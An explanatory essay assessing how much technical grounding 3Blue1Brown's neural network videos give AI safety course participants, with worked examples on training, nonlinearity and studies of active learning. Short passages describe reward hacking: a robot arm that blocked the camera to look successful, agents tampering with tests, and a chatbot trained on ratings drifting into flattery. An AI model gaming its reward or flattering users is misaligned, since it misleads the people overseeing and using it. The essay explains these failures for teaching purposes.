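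The guide is undated, but it calls Karpathy's 2022 lecture new, so it almost certainly predates the 2024 chapters, which would explain why it leaves them out. Nanda and Smith could have chosen the 2017 chapters for neural networks but didn't, probably because their readers need to write code. Karpathy builds a small program as he explains, in a lecture more than twice as long as Sanderson's four chapters together. Nanda's videos come with a partly blank notebook and automatic tests, so that readers end up with a working copy of GPT-2. Nanda and Smith think someone who can do this has basically understood the transformer. They want readers to see that backpropagation is just the chain rule, which is the subject of Sanderson's chapter 4, but they don't point to that video.

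Their goals for linear algebra are that readers understand changes of basis, meaning that the same vector can be described with different sets of coordinates, and that a vector space need not have one natural set. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives a reason this matters for interpretability. If a model multiplies a word's vector x by a matrix W, someone could replace every x with Mx, where M is any invertible matrix, and replace W with WM⁻¹. Since WM⁻¹Mx = Wx, the model would behave exactly as before, even though every number in the word's vector may have changed. It therefore makes little sense to ask what the 57th number in a word's vector means, and researchers have to look for meaningful directions instead. Neurons are different because ReLU acts on each one separately, which makes their particular coordinates special.

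By September 2025, Nanda was recommending *Essence of Linear Algebra* by name and calling linear algebra essential and by far the most valuable general mathematics for interpretability work. He assumed that readers already knew introductory machine learning, so anyone who used the neural network series would watch it before starting his programme. He again had learners code a simple transformer, and he wanted them to start small research projects after a month at most. He also recommended using language models as tutors, either to write exercises or to criticise a learner's own explanation of a concept. Because models' feedback tends to be too flattering, he suggested pretending that someone else had written the explanation.

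ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week programming bootcamp in London focused on AI safety. A few weeks before the January 2026 round, the organisers planned to send participants a notebook of readings and exercises on linear algebra, PyTorch and einops, a tool for rearranging arrays of numbers. They wanted applicants who could code well in Python and knew some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA teaches the basics of neural networks in its first week, which experienced participants may skip. That week was still optional in the ninth round, in October and November 2026. The calls for applicants describe the preparation by topic and don't list individual readings.

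*External Resources*, a personal list for newcomers to AI safety and interpretability, follows Nanda's approach. It marks *Essence of Linear Algebra*, Nanda's transformer walkthrough and ARENA's first two chapters as essential, and Karpathy's lecture series as important. It does not include Sanderson's neural network videos among its foundations.

Lists that recommend the neural network series tend to be more general. BAISC puts chapters 1 and 2 first in a set of resources meant to give "a taste of the technical side", followed by Ngo's introduction and two explanations of large language models. *Grokking the Fundamentals*, part of one learner's deep learning roadmap, recommends chapters 1 to 3 and then practice with Karpathy's videos.

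## How much technical grounding do the videos give a non-specialist?

The videos give a non-specialist a sound picture of how training shapes a network, which is enough to follow many arguments about AI safety. They contain little about reinforcement learning and probably won't enable anyone to build a network. The table compares the videos with the published learning objectives of BlueDot Impact's introductory unit, which assigned chapters 1 and 2, and MIT's *ML Fundamentals*, which assigned chapters 1 to 6.

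| Course | Objective | Chapters the course assigned | All seven chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2023 | distinguish AI, machine learning and deep learning | not covered | partly covered |
| BlueDot, 2023 | explain neural networks | covered | covered |
| BlueDot, 2023 | explain gradient descent | covered | covered |
| BlueDot, 2023 | explain backpropagation | not covered | covered |
| BlueDot, 2023 | recognise supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning | partly covered | partly covered |
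| BlueDot, 2023 | understand broadly what transformers are and how developers train them | not covered | partly covered |
| MIT, 2026 | explain at a high level how training works | covered | covered |
| MIT, 2026 | describe the basic architecture of a transformer | covered | covered |

The two 3Blue1Brown chapters that BlueDot listed fully cover only neural networks and gradient descent. BlueDot added a five-minute video on self-supervised learning and three optional readings on reinforcement learning. It listed nothing specifically on backpropagation or transformers, and Sanderson hadn't yet made his transformer chapters.

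The mismatch probably arose when BlueDot shortened the unit. Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* lists 165 minutes of material for the same week in early 2023, including chapter 3, a lecture on reinforcement learning and a video on transformers. Reynolds, who facilitated the course, added some optional readings to the lists, so BlueDot may not have required all of this material. But the list has something for every objective, which suggests that BlueDot later cut resources and kept the objectives.

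BlueDot's terms could also confuse a beginner. The unit's introduction refers to self-supervised learning, the objectives to unsupervised learning, and the note on the five-minute video to semi-supervised learning. In supervised learning, people label the examples, as with Sanderson's digits. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, and semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the data itself, as when a language model has to predict the next word of an existing text. Viewers of chapter 5 have seen an example of this, though they may not know the term.

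MIT, whose objectives are narrower, recommends the same five-minute video as an extra and lists nothing on reinforcement learning for that week.

### What a viewer in 2026 still lacks

The 2024 chapters explain a model that has been through pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Sanderson's 2026 lesson on cross-entropy explains the loss used in that stage. The videos cover later training only in a few sentences on human feedback in Sanderson and Sun's short overview.

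In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token at every position. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response, a person or program scores it, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose a model writes two solutions to a maths problem, and a checking program gives the correct one 1 point and the wrong one 0. The average score is 0.5, so the correct solution is 0.5 above average and the wrong one is 0.5 below. A simple training method would then raise the probability of each token in the correct solution and lower that of each token in the wrong one, including any sound steps it contained. Backpropagation still computes the changes, so the 2017 chapters remain relevant.

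Developers use this kind of training to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in text before answering, and agents. An agent is a model connected to a program that carries out some of its output as commands, such as running code or searching the web, and adds the results to the text the model reads. The loop in chapter 5, in which a model predicts a token, appends it and runs again, applies to both. A viewer could explain how an agent produces its next token, but not why it keeps working on a task for hours or why it might tamper with a test it was supposed to pass. This is the most serious gap in the series for someone who works on policy for current systems.

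### Following an argument about rewards

Reward misspecification, which means training a system towards a measure that differs from what people wanted, is a good test of the grounding the videos give. Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* lists it as a topic for week 2 of the 2022 course. A reward works like a loss with the sign reversed, because training raises a reward and lowers a loss.

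Reynolds gives the example of a simulated robot arm that was supposed to grab a ball but instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to have grabbed it. Chapter 2 suggests that if the score depended on what the camera showed, blocking the view could score as high as grasping the ball, and training would then not favor the grasp. Someone who thinks of AI as software that follows instructions may instead settle on a more complicated explanation, such as that the arm misunderstood its task or decided to cheat.

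The same reasoning helps with policy questions. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and users approve of 70% of its frank answers but 80% of its flattering ones. Training will favour flattery, whatever the company intended. More data would show more precisely what users approve of, and more computing power might help the model match it more closely, but neither would make the chatbot franker. A policy reader who understands this will ask what the company measured before accepting more training as a remedy.

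Chapter 2 shows the viewer a training procedure guided only by the slope of the loss, which makes it easier to believe that a loophole can arise without anyone looking for it. A comparison to a school that teaches to the test could explain much of this without neural networks, but the comparison is imperfect because teachers know what the test is for.

### A misleading sentence about rewards

BlueDot Impact also uses its loose wording about reward functions and gradient descent in the key takeaways of AI Foundations, where it writes that a neural network "has its reward function optimised through gradient descent".

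Training changes a model's parameters but leaves the reward function the same. A novice could think that training improves the reward function, because in everyday English to optimise something is to improve it, whereas a specialist optimises a function by finding the inputs that give it the best value. The novice might then conclude that a badly chosen reward will correct itself if training goes on long enough. In the earlier example, a step of gradient descent moved w from 3 to 2.6, but the formula for the loss was still (w − 1)². If the developers should have used (w − 5)², further steps will only take w closer to 1, when it should be moving towards 5.

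The word "has" could also mislead, because it suggests that the network contains a reward function and consults it. Ngo warns against this idea in his week 2 notes. The reward function changes a system's behaviour during training, but the system doesn't refer to it while carrying out a task, such as playing StarCraft. Its goals may therefore differ from the reward even if the developers chose the reward well. Ngo treats this as a separate problem, called goal misgeneralisation.

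To use human feedback, developers often train a second network as the reward function. It learns to predict which responses people will prefer, and developers use its predictions to score the chatbot. The second network has its own parameters and loss, and training the chatbot doesn't by itself correct the second network's mistakes.

It would be clearer to say that gradient descent changes a network's parameters to lower its loss. Someone who remembers chapter 2 should be able to make that correction, since Sanderson spends much of the video adjusting parameters while the cost formula stays fixed.

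### An exercise on nonlinearity

Ngo's 2022 exercise on removing the nonlinear functions from a deep network includes a hint to write out the equations for a network with one hidden layer.

The smallest two-layer network has one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y. Let h = 2x + 1 and y = 3h − 4. Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = 3(2x + 1) − 4 = 6x − 1, which a single layer could compute. If the network applies ReLU, so that the output layer receives max(0, h), the results change wherever h is negative.

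| x | h | y without ReLU | y with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | −13 | −4 |
| −1 | −1 | −7 | −4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

With ReLU, the graph is flat at −4 until x reaches −0.5 and then rises with a slope of 6. No single linear layer can produce that bend. A network with many hidden units can combine many bends to approximate complicated curves.

The same substitution works for layers of any size. Without its sigmoids, Sanderson's 13,002-parameter digit network would be equivalent to a single layer with 7,850 parameters (784 × 10 weights and 10 biases). Removing the nonlinear function from a multilayer perceptron block in GPT-3 would collapse the block's two matrices into one with about 151 million parameters, an eighth as many.

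Chapter 1 contains everything needed for the exercise, but watching it may not prepare a viewer to do it. Sanderson introduces the sigmoid as a way to squeeze numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so a viewer could easily think that is its only purpose. Chapter 7 comes closer to the answer, because its Michael Jordan neuron needs ReLU to give a clean yes or no. The viewer still has to substitute one equation into another. This takes a few minutes with a pencil, and a viewer can finish the video without doing it.

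### Watching compared with practice

Nanda sets a harder test for people who want to do interpretability research. Before moving on from the basics of machine learning, they should be able to write and train a network in PyTorch that recognises handwritten digits. Sanderson uses this task throughout the 2017 chapters, so someone who has watched them should know what most parts of the program are for. They would still have to load the images, get the dimensions of each layer right, choose a step size, and fix the training if the loss doesn't fall. PyTorch handles backpropagation automatically, so the calculus in chapter 4 would probably help less than some practice in Python. In chapter 1, Sanderson refers viewers who want hands-on practice to a free online textbook by Michael Nielsen that comes with code.

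No published study seems to measure what AI safety students learn from these videos. BlueDot's ratings show only whether participants liked its videos in general, and research in other subjects suggests that students can misjudge how much they have learned.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, ran a randomised experiment with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. In one class, students listened to a polished lecture and filled in the solutions to problems along with the instructor. In the other, they tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for a second topic. On tests of 12 multiple-choice questions, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to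 about the 68th percentile, but they rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

These were live lectures, and even the active classes spent about half their time listening to the instructor. The mistaken impression also isn't universal. In another randomised crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they learned more from the active sessions. The paper suggests that people who already have a degree may judge their own learning better. If so, ratings from AI safety courses with many graduates may be more trustworthy than those of the Harvard students.

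A study of an online psychology course comes closer to watching videos at home. In *Learning is Not a Spectator Sport*, Koedinger, McLaughlin and colleagues (2015) compared how much students watched, read and practised with how well they did. Students practised by answering interactive questions with hints and feedback. In their statistical model, one standard deviation more practice went with quiz scores 0.44 standard deviations higher. The same increase in either watching or reading went with scores about 0.065 standard deviations higher.

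| Students | Bottom quarter on quizzes | Top quarter on quizzes | Top quarter on final exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| watched a lot, practised little | 46% | 5% | 15% |
| practised a lot, watched little | 13% | 42% | 16% |
| did a lot of both | 2% | 52% | 31% |

The students chose how much to practise, so some of the difference may reflect motivation or ability, although the model adjusted for initial test scores. The quiz and practice questions also came from the same organisation's materials, which would favour students who had practised. The lecturer wrote the final exam, so it is a fairer comparison. On that exam, only practising was hardly better than only watching at getting students into the top quarter, and doing both was about twice as effective as doing either one.

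Koedinger's team later found a similar advantage for practice over reading across four courses, one of them in computer science. According to The Hechinger Report, exercises were about six times as effective as reading, but the data on video watching were incomplete.

Watching may also make people overconfident. In the six experiments in *Easier Seen Than Done*, with 2,225 participants, people who repeatedly watched others perform a skill came to believe they could do it too, but they didn't get better at tasks such as throwing darts, moonwalking and playing an online game. This is more relevant to Nanda's test than to BlueDot's objectives, since explaining gradient descent is not much like the tasks in the experiments.

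In 3Blue1Brown's *Recommendations* (2020), Sanderson calls videos and books an easy way to be introduced to new mathematics, but says that for lasting, deeper understanding "there really is no substitute for practice". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he distinguished explanation, which videos can provide, from education, which involves drawing ideas out of students through projects and personal encouragement. He also said that many people who teach themselves go wrong by skipping calculations, and that without homework, "people just don't do it".

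In *What exercises go best with 3 blue 1 brown's linear algebra*, a learner wrote that the channel was a much better introduction than other resources, but that its videos typically had about one exercise per concept, too few to check whether they had really understood.

### Does a conceptual course need practice?

Organisers can reply that they never set out to teach practical skills. That is true of MIT, and Ngo told people who wanted to learn programming or machine learning to take other courses. This is a good reason not to hold policy readers to Nanda's test, because someone who has never written a training loop can still understand why a chatbot trained on ratings might flatter its users.

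It is a weaker defence of watching the videos without practice, because practice doesn't have to involve programming. The physics students solved problems on paper, and the psychology students answered questions about psychology. Ngo's exercise on nonlinearity needs only school algebra. In 2023, BlueDot Impact wanted participants to be able to explain gradient descent to someone new to machine learning, which they could practise on each other. It also went through some exercises in the live session. MIT's week 0 lists no exercises and has no meeting, so a participant can finish the two hours of video without having to explain or calculate anything.
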